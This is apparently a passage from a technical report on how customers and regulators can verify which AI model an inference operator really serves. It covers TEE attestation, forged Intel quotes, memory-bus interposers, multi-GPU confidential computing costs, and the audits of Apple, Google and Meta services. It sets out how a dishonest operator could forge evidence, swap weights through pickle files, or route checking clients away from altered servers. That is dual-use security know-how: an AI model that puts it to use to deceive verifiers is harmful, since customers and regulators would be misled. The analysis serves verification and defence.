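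Rezabek and colleagues prove that DCEA is as secure as an idealised TEE that can attest to being in the cloud, even if the attacker controls all the host's software. Their proof assumes that the attacker can't forge Intel's signature, but an operator with a stolen Intel key can. In one variant of the design, the CVM compares the measurements itself and releases only a yes or no, to keep the data centre's location private. Forgery seems to be a serious problem for this variant, because the operator could put a yes in a forged quote.

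Sending the full TPM evidence is safer, but the operator might get that evidence from a genuine rented server, using the customer's nonce, and attach it to a forged quote. Also checking the PIID would help, because a quote forged with a stolen key carries the identity of the server the key came from. Rezabek and colleagues recommend combining DCEA with POE for a related reason, since POE identifies the server's owner and DCEA checks its hypervisor.

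DCEA takes about 0.6 seconds on a rented CVM, which is negligible if the customer checks once per connection. The larger obstacle is limited support from cloud companies. Of the five that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google offered everything DCEA needs in both settings. DCEA also can't yet run on AMD's processors because they have no runtime registers.

### A colluding provider and a moved server

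Neither design protects against a provider that helps the operator cheat. The provider could sign a POE for a server in the operator's warehouse, certify a TPM there, or leave the server in place and let the operator's technician in with an interposer. Rezabek and colleagues accept this limit by including the provider's physical security in the trusted computing base. They note that the customer still has the CVM's ordinary protection if the link to the TPM fails. That protection isn't enough for a customer checking on an operator with physical access.

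A more ordinary problem is that a server may move after the provider has endorsed it. Companies sell old servers and transfer them between buildings, and a provider may forget to update its records. Bronk and colleagues' sample endorsement is valid from June 2, 2026 to June 2, 2031, because Intel's generator defaults to five years. If the operator acquired a server with that endorsement in December 2026 and put it in its own building, the server could keep producing acceptable evidence for another four and a half years.

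| Situation | POE | DCEA |
|---|---|---|
| Operator uses a server that no provider has endorsed | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Operator endorses its own server | Accepts it, unless the customer rejects the signer | Accepts it, if the customer trusts the operator's TPM certificates |
| Operator changes the hypervisor on an endorsed bare-metal server | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Server moves with its TPM after endorsement | Accepts it until the endorsement expires | Accepts it while the TPM's certificate is valid |
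| Provider colludes with the operator | Accepts it | Accepts it |

A factory reset gives the server a new PIID, so its old endorsement no longer matches. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset when a server changes owner, but whoever controls the server has to perform it, and a dishonest operator wouldn't. POE has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so the provider would have to revoke the certificate that signed it, which also invalidates every other endorsement signed under that certificate. Signing fewer endorsements under each certificate would reduce the number invalidated, and having endorsements expire after one month instead of five years would make a moved server much less useful.

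DCEA's timing check doesn't detect a server being moved out of its protected building, because the TPM and the CPU travel together and no request has to go anywhere else. Rezabek and colleagues assume that someone clears the server's sensitive keys before it leaves.

### Approved chips, seals and inspectors

Research on verifying AI developers suggests other ways to limit what an owner can do. Most also require someone other than the operator to have access to the server.

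A verifier can keep a list of approved processors and reject quotes signed with a key from any other. This doesn't stop someone who has stolen a key from a listed server. The list is small, since the PIIDs of 100,000 servers would take up at most 3.2 megabytes, but providers may be reluctant to publish their inventories. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a server could prove it is on the list without revealing which entry it is, though the provider would still have to supply the entries.

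The Proof of Cloud alliance uses human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. According to *Physical integrity*, this was the only one of the alliance's three planned levels in operation. The second would use DCEA, and the third would monitor hardware continuously. Inspection doesn't scale well because the witnesses have to check every CPU. The alliance had also not yet given outsiders a way to search its register.

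Checking a random sample would be cheaper but wouldn't detect much. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers and has stolen the key from one of them, which is enough to forge quotes for the whole fleet. An inspector who opens 50 servers has a 5% chance of choosing that one, and even then won't find anything if the operator has already removed the interposer. A verifier might do better by counting PIIDs, because it would be suspicious if a large service seemed to run on a single server.

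**Tamper-evident enclosures.** A seal or sensor on a server's case can show whether someone has opened it since the last inspection. Rezabek and colleagues propose that a trusted authority could use such enclosures and intrusion records to vouch for servers on a company's own premises. They haven't built this system, which they compare to Apple's programme for protecting its server hardware. Running costs could be high because technicians have to open servers to replace failed memory, and an inspector would have to reseal each one.

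These measures would work better together. An inspector could watch a factory reset, record the new PIID, seal the case and sign a short-lived endorsement. The reset would make any already stolen Intel key useless, because quotes signed with it would carry the old PIID. The seal would reveal a later attempt to fit an interposer, if the inspector came back to check it. POE's format already allows someone other than the owner to sign, but nobody seems to offer such a service.

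An operator can give up physical control by renting servers from a cloud company. This needs no new technology. Apple is doing it for part of its Private Cloud Compute, and NVIDIA describes that part as running on Google Cloud. The operator has to pay the cloud company's prices, and a lab that has already built its own data centres would have to move its inference out of them.

If several unrelated companies host the same open-weight model, customers can also compare their answers, and one honest host may be enough to expose a substitution. A disagreement wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated, though, because the same weights can produce different answers on different hardware or with different settings. Adding hosts also weakens secrecy, since each one is another place where a secret can leak.

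The simplest case is a server that the customer owns. NVIDIA has published a design in which a model provider sends encrypted weights to the customer's premises and releases the key only after attestation. The provider can't open the server, so the customer has much less reason to fear a forged quote. But few customers have the hardware to run a very large model.

Restoring the stronger memory encryption of Intel's older SGX design would block the known interposer attacks, but operators would have to buy new processors and accept some loss of speed and memory. The Trustless TEE Initiative is a longer-term project to develop open chip designs that outsiders can inspect. One part is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in its silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. *Physical integrity* describes the work on the signing chip as a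 four-year programme and says the initiative's full TEE still needs a feasibility study.

### Servers that never attest

Even if the hardware worked perfectly and nobody could forge a quote, an operator could still run a different model on servers that aren't attested. Suppose an operator has 1,000 attested servers running the audited model and 200 ordinary servers running a cheaper one. Every quote would be true, because the ordinary servers don't produce any, but the quotes couldn't prove that the operator has no other servers.

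A customer can close this gap for their own requests by refusing any connection without valid evidence. The gap still matters to customers whose software doesn't check, and to people who rely on someone else's checks, such as a regulator who wants to know that everyone is getting the audited model. A client reveals that it checks when it asks for an attestation quote, so the operator can send it to an attested server and send everyone else to ordinary ones.

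The operator couldn't sort customers this way if every client asked for evidence by default. Outsiders could read an app's code to confirm that it checks each connection, but many customers write their own software and may leave the check out.

An auditor could instead collect answers from randomly chosen users and check that each one has a valid signature. If ordinary servers handle 1% of requests, a sample of 300 answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one without a valid signature. The auditor has to get the sample from the users, because an operator supplying it could omit the requests that went to ordinary servers.

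A regulator could also try to count the operator's hardware, starting with chip makers' records. NVIDIA has announced closer oversight of how its technology is sold, deployed and accessed, though for export control and national security reasons. Even a complete list of purchases would miss servers that the operator rents, and it wouldn't prevent the operator from forwarding requests to another company's model.

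Billing records offer a partial check on both. If the attested servers can generate at most 10 billion tokens a day and the operator bills for 12 billion, other machines must have produced at least 2 billion. But an operator who bills for 8 billion could have generated them all on attested servers, or left some of those servers idle and used cheaper ones.

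## Can a cluster that serves a frontier-size model be attested?

A cluster can be attested if the model fits on one eight-GPU server. NVIDIA ships both the hardware and the checking software for its Hopper and Blackwell generations. If a model spans several servers, the operator has to use its own software to combine the evidence from each server, and there seems to be no standard way to do this. NVIDIA also sells a rack that it says protects 72 GPUs as a single unit, but it has published much less about how an outsider would check one.

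Large models need many GPUs mainly because of memory. Kimi K2 takes up 554 gigabytes when packaged and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill seven of them. The GPUs also need room for the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for each conversation in progress. Operators divide models in several ways and often combine them:

- In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of each layer. The GPUs add up their partial results within each layer, in a step called an all-reduce.
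- In pipeline parallelism, each GPU or server holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next.
- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. Each GPU holds some of these experts.

If fifteen GPUs hold the audited weights and the sixteenth holds altered ones, the customer isn't getting the audited model. Someone who can change the data passing between GPUs can change the answers without touching any weights. Even on a server with the right weights file, the software that assigns the work could skip some layers or load the same ones twice.

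### Protected PCIe on Hopper

Inside a server, GPUs exchange data over NVIDIA's fast links, called NVLink. Chips called NVSwitches connect these links so that any GPU can reach any other. According to NVIDIA's documentation, ordinary confidential mode treats both the links and the switches as untrusted, so a Hopper GPU would have to use its copy engines to encrypt everything it sent to another GPU. This adds delay and can slow some workloads. Protected PCIe, Hopper's multi-GPU mode, avoids the delay by trusting NVLink and sending the data unencrypted.

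*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the only arrangement this mode supports, an air-cooled server with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, all assigned to a single CVM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted and sent through a staging buffer.

NVIDIA provides a checking program, which works like this:

1. It counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is set up for confidential computing.
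2. It collects a signed report from every GPU and verifies the reports, either locally or through NVIDIA's remote service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. It checks the topology, meaning whether the devices are connected to each other in the expected arrangement.
5. It puts the GPUs into the ready state and shows the result of each check.

The sample output in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. Fresh reports from both groups don't prove that the GPUs and switches are in the same server, so the topology check is essential. A remote customer can't tell whether this check ran unless the CPU's quote covers the program that performs it. The program also has built-in acceptance rules, so a customer who wants stricter ones has to examine the reports separately.

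The unencrypted links are vulnerable to physical attack. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that an attacker could compromise the data on them and called the mode an explicit trade of security for performance. It added that equipment for decoding NVLink is probably hard to get, and that fitting a tap would probably require modifying the circuit board, which could disturb the signals enough for the user to notice. For an operator who wants to lie about the model, forging the CPU's quote is an easier physical attack. The unencrypted links matter more for the secrecy of prompts, because they carry intermediate results computed from the prompts.

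Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while the CVM is running. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), an application crashes if it exhausts the counter values used to encrypt transfers to the GPU, and the operator has to restart the CVM to get new keys. Verifiers should therefore expect occasional restarts from honest operators and attest the server again after each one.

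### Encrypted links on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, so the operator no longer has to choose between trusting the links and sending everything through the copy engines. Up to eight GPUs can belong to one CVM.

Nertney and Mandakolathur described this feature in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per CVM. A user later confirmed in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200 GPUs were working with full link encryption on the 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page for confidential containers now lists the B200 for multi-GPU use. Intel's attestation service also supports the feature and can check a CVM and its GPUs in one procedure (Intel, 2026).

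On such a host, all the GPUs have to go to the same CVM. An operator whose model needs only four can run two copies inside that CVM but can't give each copy its own. NVIDIA also sells Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs, but the multi-GPU protection it documents for this generation covers at most eight.

### The 72-GPU rack

In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) called it the first to extend confidential computing across an entire rack, with encryption on every link. The hardware is now on sale, and NVIDIA says it is in full production.

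| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected unit | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Hardware on sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Listed for confidential containers | Yes | Yes, including multi-GPU B200 | No |

NVIDIA says that Rubin supports confidential computing, so its absence from the container list may only mean that this software doesn't support it yet. But a customer also needs to know which devices sign reports, where the reference values come from and how the reports are tied together. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA announced a talk on attesting "dozens of GPUs, CPUs, and NVSwitches as a unified trusted system". Their summary lists the open problems, including gaps in the standards for attestation policies and the difficulty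 of binding separate components together. Without that binding, an operator could substitute a genuine GPU report from another rack.

The CPU's evidence will also differ because Vera is NVIDIA's own Arm-based processor, so a verifier can't use the Intel and AMD fields that hold a weight hash on current servers. NVIDIA would presumably vouch for both the CPU and the GPUs, so the customer would have to trust one manufacturer instead of two. The published interposer attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, and it is unclear how well Vera would resist one.

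Technicians can remove a switch tray from this rack while the rest keeps running, so the set of attested devices can change in the middle of a session. The system would have to attest a new tray before sending any data through it.

### Joining two servers

When a model spans several servers, they exchange data over an ordinary network that the operator controls. The CVMs therefore have to encrypt the traffic between them, and each has to verify that the other end is a CVM running the right software. They can use the same methods that secure a customer's connection, except that each CVM has to check the other's quote.

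Each CVM also needs a reference value for the other. If all the servers start from the same image, the image can't contain its own hash, because adding it would change the hash. Each CVM can instead read its own measurements and require the other's to be identical. The customer then only has to compare one set of measurements with published values.

This works only if the servers have identical settings, including the root hash of the weights. To keep that hash the same, each server can attach a disk with the complete model and read only the part it needs. With dm-verity, the unused part takes up disk space but adds no hashing time. Giving each part its own hash reduces the disk space each server needs, but the hashes change whenever the operator divides the model differently, and the verifier needs a trusted list of which hash belongs in which position.

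Each server's position has to come from outside the shared settings. The host could supply it at startup, and the measured software could then confirm over the encrypted connection that no part is missing or repeated.

A central key broker, as in NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, could instead control which servers join the cluster by giving the decryption key for the weights only to servers that pass attestation. If the operator runs the broker, the customer has to verify the broker too.

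Some services use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate answers, sending the KV cache from the first group to the second. Both groups then need attestation. A quantized copy of the model could probably continue from the original's cache, so an operator who attested only the first group could save money by running the quantized copy on the second.

### A model split over two eight-GPU servers

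Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Two servers, each with eight H100s, together have 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory. Server A holds layers 1 to 30 and server B holds layers 31 to 60, with each layer split across that server's eight GPUs. Customers connect to server A.

| Evidence | Number | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| CPU quotes | 2 | Both servers started the approved software, with the root hash of the complete model |
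| GPU reports | 16 | Sixteen different GPUs have approved firmware and are in Protected PCIe mode |
| Switch reports | 8 | Eight different switches have approved firmware and settings |
| Topology checks | 2 | Each server's GPUs and switches are connected as expected |
| Server-to-server keys | 2 | Each end of the connection belongs to the CVM in the matching quote |
| Layer assignments | 2 | A runs layers 1 to 30 and B runs layers 31 to 60 |
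| Customer's connection key | 1 | The connection ends inside A's CVM |

The first three rows contain 26 signed reports. If every GPU report has 64 measurements, as on the H100 that Gu and colleagues examined, the GPUs alone supply 1,024.

A customer who checked only server A could still receive altered answers, because the operator could run B as an ordinary server with different weights in layers 31 to 60. Everything in A's evidence would still be true. To prevent this, A's measured software must work with B only if B is attested. A customer who has read that software can then rely on A's quote alone.

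This arrangement also gives a dishonest operator more targets. With a key stolen from any one Intel server, the operator could forge B's quote, and A would accept it and attest to the whole cluster. Splitting a model across more machines therefore makes the attestation easier to forge for someone with physical access, unless the verifier also checks each machine's location.

### Dozens of reports, replacements and updates

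A verifier can check many reports by applying the same rule to each. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool gives a sample policy that accepts the results only if every device is a GPU with secure boot on and debugging disabled. But the rule covers only the reports the verifier receives, so if the operator withheld one of the sixteen, the other fifteen would still pass. The verifier must also check that it has the expected number of reports and that no device appears twice.

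Larger systems have other components that sign evidence. NVIDIA's documentation for one switch system lists at least five, for its management controller, a programmable chip, the CPU's firmware, the NVSwitch firmware and the operating system's startup code. Having every customer examine all this on every connection would be impractical. Measured software in each CVM can check the local devices and put a hash of the results in the CPU's quote, so an auditor can still request the full set.

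Hardware failures change the list of devices. Protected PCIe doesn't support a server with only seven working GPUs, so one failed GPU takes a whole Hopper server out of service. If this happened to server B in the example, server A would have to stop answering, attest B's replacement and confirm that it has loaded layers 31 to 60. A customer who relies on A's software to enforce this can keep the same connection, but one who collected all 26 reports directly would need new reports for the replacement.

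Updates cause a similar problem, because old and new software run side by side until the operator has restarted every server. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires operators to register the hash of a CVM's image as a reference value before the production keys can be released. During the changeover, a verifier has to accept both the old and the new measurements. It should remove the old ones promptly afterwards, or the operator could return to a version with a known flaw. If the servers require identical measurements, the operator has to update A and B together. A service with many copies of the model can do this one copy at a time without going offline.

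### What confidential mode costs on one GPU

Most measurements of confidential mode are for a single GPU. Allen and colleagues cite a loss of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) rented H100 machines from Microsoft's cloud with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced Llama2 7B's throughput, measured in tokens generated per second, by between 4.4% and 7.5%. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer prompts, because the GPU then did more arithmetic per command.

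On newer hardware, the result depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel TDX processor. They work at Confidential.ai, not for the chip maker, but they may still have an interest in the outcome. They compared each confidential run with an ordinary one on the same host and disks.

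| Tested by | GPU and serving software | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, vLLM | Llama2 7B | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, unmodified vLLM | Qwen3.5-9B | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, unmodified SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |

The large losses come from the way the CPU and GPU communicate. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds more. The extra time for each step of text generation is therefore roughly

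extra time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In the vLLM test, the CPU sent about 185 commands per step, which should add 2.2 milliseconds, and Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. Serving software can bundle many commands into a "CUDA graph" that the GPU runs as one unit. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, bundling all of them reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

SGLang's second problem was that confidential mode made the GPU wait while it sent each chosen token back to the CPU. Normally, SGLang lets the GPU begin the next step during this transfer. Moving the transfer to a separate worker thread fixed the problem. Comparing the two rows in the table overstates the patch's effect, because the patched result comes from a much larger model than the unpatched one. But on a single GPU, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched ordinary mode.

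Weights also load more slowly in confidential mode. Without it, data reached the GPU at 51.6 gigabytes a second. With it, the speed was 3.5 gigabytes a second in one test and about 10 in others, so filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take 18 to 52 seconds. The slowdown matters most for a service that often swaps models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier finding that swapping is faster without confidential mode.

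### The cost on four and eight GPUs

Encrypting NVLink slows communication between GPUs, and software patches can't remove the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured 10% to 18% less bandwidth, and small transfers took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. A real service slows down less because its GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data.

The main test ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token, with 4-bit weights on the patched SGLang. It used 32 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Across eight GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another, each based on five runs per mode. Across four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%, and four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of eight.

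Shorter answers made the loss much larger:

| Length of answer | Throughput lost on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

These figures come from single runs and can be off by about two percentage points, as the repeated runs at 2,048 tokens show. The slowdown comes from reading the prompt, when the GPUs exchange results for many tokens at once and keep the links busy. They exchange much less data at a time while writing the answer. A long answer therefore spreads the initial delay over more tokens, while a service that classifies documents with one-word answers would see nearly the full slowdown on every request.

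How an operator divides the model also seems to affect the loss. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax's attention layers between GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With Qwen3.5-397B and no such split, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. Both tests used 256-token answers, but the models and the number of GPUs differed, so the division may not explain the whole difference.

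NVIDIA's own figures are similar. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs and advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its table shows losses of 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. The loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings. NVIDIA also collected the time to the first token, which is the delay before an answer begins, but left it out of the table.

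On this evidence, speed is no longer a strong reason to refuse attestation for a model on one server, if the operator uses patched software. Neither benchmark covers a model split between servers. Confidential mode probably slows that setup more, because it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so the data has to pass through both CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 normally, and an overhead of up to 90% for encrypting the network traffic.

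Suppose layer 30 of the two-server model outputs 16 kilobytes per token. At 3 gigabytes a second, sending this to server B takes about 5 microseconds, which is negligible while the model is generating text. A 50,000-token prompt produces 0.8 gigabytes, which takes about 0.27 seconds to send instead of 0.02, not counting network encryption. Splitting every layer across both servers would require transfers at all 60 layers, so an operator who wants attestation has a good reason to split the model between layers or keep it on one server.

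## What do commercial confidential inference services attest to?

Most commercial confidential inference services attest to the code that handles a customer's data. Apple, Google and Meta run such services for their own apps, but none seems to promise evidence of which weights produced an answer. Tinfoil does promise this, and publishes enough for a customer to check the weights independently.

### Transparency logs and reproducible builds

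A customer can't tell from a launch measurement what the software behind it does. Providers therefore publish their measurements in a transparency log, a public record that its keeper can't edit without leaving evidence. A typical system works like this:

1. Before a new release goes into service, the provider adds its measurement to the log.
2. The log's keeper arranges all the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root hash.
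3. A client that connects to the service receives a quote and a proof that the log contains the measurement in it. For a log with a million entries, the proof is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
4. If the log doesn't contain the measurement, the client refuses to send anything.

Deleting or changing an entry would change the root hash. Anyone who has saved an earlier root can ask for proof that the current tree still contains every entry from the earlier one. A dishonest keeper could show one customer a tree that nobody else sees, so outsiders also have to compare the roots they receive.

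A provider can still log a dishonest release. The log only ensures that anyone can find the release, so someone still has to inspect it. How much they can learn depends on what else the provider publishes. A hash alone shows only that the software changed on a certain day. If the provider also publishes the binaries (the compiled programs that the server runs), a specialist can reverse-engineer them. Source code is much easier to read, but the reader then needs to confirm that it produced the binaries in use.

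A reproducible build lets others check that a binary came from a particular source. In the process Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, one party builds the program and publishes it, and the others rebuild it from the same source, compare the results and discard their copies. Any of them can build first. Ordinary build tools often insert details such as the date, so the same source can produce different bytes each time. Compiling the program, building the container and packaging the image all have to be reproducible, or the final hashes won't match. If this isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with its source, or relying on a third party's build. Both alternatives require more trust in whoever does the analysis or the build.

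### Five services compared

| Service | What the published hashes cover | Does it promise specific weights? | Can outsiders check what a hash stands for? | Who owns the machines? | Does the client check before sending data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | All code on the server | No | Yes, from the binaries and some source code | Apple | Yes |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | All binaries | No | Yes, once Apple publishes the binaries | Google | Yes |
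| Google's Private AI Compute | Application binaries | No | Only auditors whom Google admits | Google | Indirectly, through Google's own systems |
| Meta's Private Processing | CVM images and LLM prompts | Apparently not | Outside auditors couldn't reproduce the images | Meta | Yes |
| Tinfoil | Firmware, operating system, containers, configuration and weights | Yes | Yes, by rebuilding everything | Not stated in its architecture guide | Yes |

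The only service that promises specific weights is also the only one whose models are public. The two facts are probably related, because customers can check the root hash of a public model themselves. A hash of Apple's or Google's secret weights would be much less useful to most customers, and these companies built their services to reassure people about the privacy of their messages and photos.

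### Apple's log covers code

Apple's 2024 overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes how an iPhone or Mac sends out a request that is too demanding for the device. The device encrypts the request, which contains the prompt and the name of the desired model, only to servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. Apple promises to publish the binaries within 90 days of logging a release, so a release may be in use for almost three months before outsiders can examine it.

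Apple gives model files the same integrity protection as code, using the method that protects system files on a Mac. This should stop an intruder from swapping the weights. But Apple decides which model files are genuine, and it has committed to publishing measurements only of code. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as recorded by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists "cloud-distributed assets" that can affect a server between restarts. It doesn't specify whether these include weights. If they do, servers with the same launch measurement could run different models.

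Researchers can run Apple's logged releases on their own Macs and, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, test them with "demonstration models". This lets them study the software that loads a model without having the production weights. Apple pays up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that takes control of a server and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. It lists no reward for showing that a server used the wrong model, though it will consider serious problems that aren't listed.

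Apple takes more precautions against physical attacks than the other providers describe. It photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server then receives a certificate, and devices won't send data to a server that lacks one. Researchers have proposed similar inspections for binding an operator, and Apple already carries out its own on a large scale.

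But Apple designs the chip, issues the certificate and runs the service. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative for ordinary hardware, calls Apple's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust are "essentially the same party". Users get strong protection against a rogue technician, but they still have to trust Apple not to change the model.

### Apple on Google's servers

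Apple began extending the service to Google Cloud in June 2026. The new servers use Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several measures that would also make it harder to lie about the software:

- For components that could leak user data, the evidence comes from at least two roots of trust, supplied by independent vendors.
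- An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the fleet, which should make it hard to add a server unnoticed.
- The promise of public inspection extends to the host's firmware and operating system. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, add that the host software is open source.
- A separate CVM holds the attested keys, so a bug in the serving software shouldn't expose them.

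A forged Intel quote alone shouldn't pass this system's checks. Apple also can't open the servers without Google's help, which answers much of the objection in *OpenPcc*. Google isn't fully independent, though, because it worked with Apple on the models. The evidence still concerns software approved by Apple, and Apple doesn't promise that it will identify the weights.

The protections arrived in stages. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the service as a preview that would expand over the summer and said an updated security guide was due later in the year. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's.

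### Google's internal checks

Google's Private AI Compute launched in November 2025 for features such as summaries in the Pixel phone's Recorder app. It runs Gemini models on Google's own TPU chips. The phone relies on a longer chain of trust than an iPhone does, which Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe in their review for the security firm NCC Group:

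1. The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts its data so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
2. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the private key. It decrypts data only for a server with a valid token.
3. Borg Prime, the system that schedules jobs across Google's network, issues that token after checking the server's attestation.

Google therefore checks its own servers against its own reference values, and the phone relies on the result. Google publishes hashes of the application binaries before using them, but outsiders have nothing to compare the hashes with. Anderson and colleagues conclude that only Google and auditors it gives internal access can verify whether someone has compromised the system.

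In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". Anderson and colleagues, however, consider users well protected from a malicious insider, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data. Google could do this by having Borg Prime approve a modified server.

Anderson and colleagues didn't blame Google for this limit and knew of no commercially reasonable protection it had left out. A chip has to work on unencrypted data, so whoever designs it could always add a way to leak the data. Cryptographic methods can avoid this in theory, either by computing on encrypted data or by splitting the work between several companies. But today's methods handle only simple tasks, and AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation.

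This is a good defence of the privacy design, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check Google's claim about a model, because then the party in doubt is Google as a whole. Apple's use of chips from several vendors also shows that a company can avoid being the only root of trust for its service, at least if it is willing to use other companies' hardware.

The NCC Group review took 100 person-days and produced 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. It didn't cover the AMD-based platform that isolates the CPU servers. The reviewers also found that Google's instructions for auditing the log didn't explain how to validate the keys that sign its entries, so a check could pass with an attacker's key. It was also unclear whether some programs depended on configuration files that the log didn't track. If one of those files determined which model to load, the log wouldn't show a change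 of model.

Google says it will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases. Its cloud customers already have more independence, since they can have Intel's attestation service, rather than Google, check some of their confidential workloads.

### What auditors found at Meta

Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, on AMD CVMs and NVIDIA GPUs. Before sending a message, the app compares the server's measurements with a third-party log, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Cloudflare keeps the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) lists CVM images and hashes of LLM prompts as examples of what the log contains. The prompts are presumably the fixed instructions Meta gives the model. Logging them is unusual and useful, since changing the instructions can alter a model's answers as noticeably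 as changing the weights.

Trail of Bits, another security firm, examined the system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most notable ones and how Meta fixed them. Several would have let an attacker keep the right launch measurement while changing what the server did or hiding what it was. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* rates these five as high:

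| Finding | Why it matters for a measurement |
|---|---|
| An attacker could inject environment variables | These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and some can make it load extra code |
| The host could inject ACPI tables | The launch measurement doesn't cover the code in them |
| Attestation lacked a guarantee of freshness | An attacker could reuse old evidence |
| The client didn't check the firmware version against the chip's certificate | A compromised machine with old firmware could claim to have a newer version |
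| The evidence wasn't tied to Meta's own machines | An attacker could use a genuine AMD server somewhere else |

The last fix protects users from outsiders but not from Meta, because Meta would decide which machines count as its own. It therefore does little to prove the model's identity.

Trail of Bits also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the CVM images, which made them harder to review. The log could show that everyone was getting the same image, but not that the image matched the source code.

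Trail of Bits also found that Meta stored and loaded its models as pickle files, a Python format. A pickle file can contain code that runs when a program opens it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an earlier post about Apple's service, mentions an attack the firm developed that uses this to swap a model's weights during loading. The firm rated the issue at Meta as only informational. That is reasonable if something else protects the files, but otherwise the issue would matter a lot to a customer who wants to know which model is running.

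Meta has since extended Private Processing to whole conversations with its AI, in a feature called Incognito Chat. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes the same check against Cloudflare's log. Meta's technical white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, still describes attestation as supporting guarantees about code, namely that the "valid and correct code" is running and that it uses data only for the stated purpose. The service also has a separate flaw in how it ties its evidence to a connection.

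### Relays that hide the customer

Apple, Google and Meta send requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's IP address. Apple and Google also replace the user's identity with anonymous credentials. They do this so that an attacker can't pick out one person's data.

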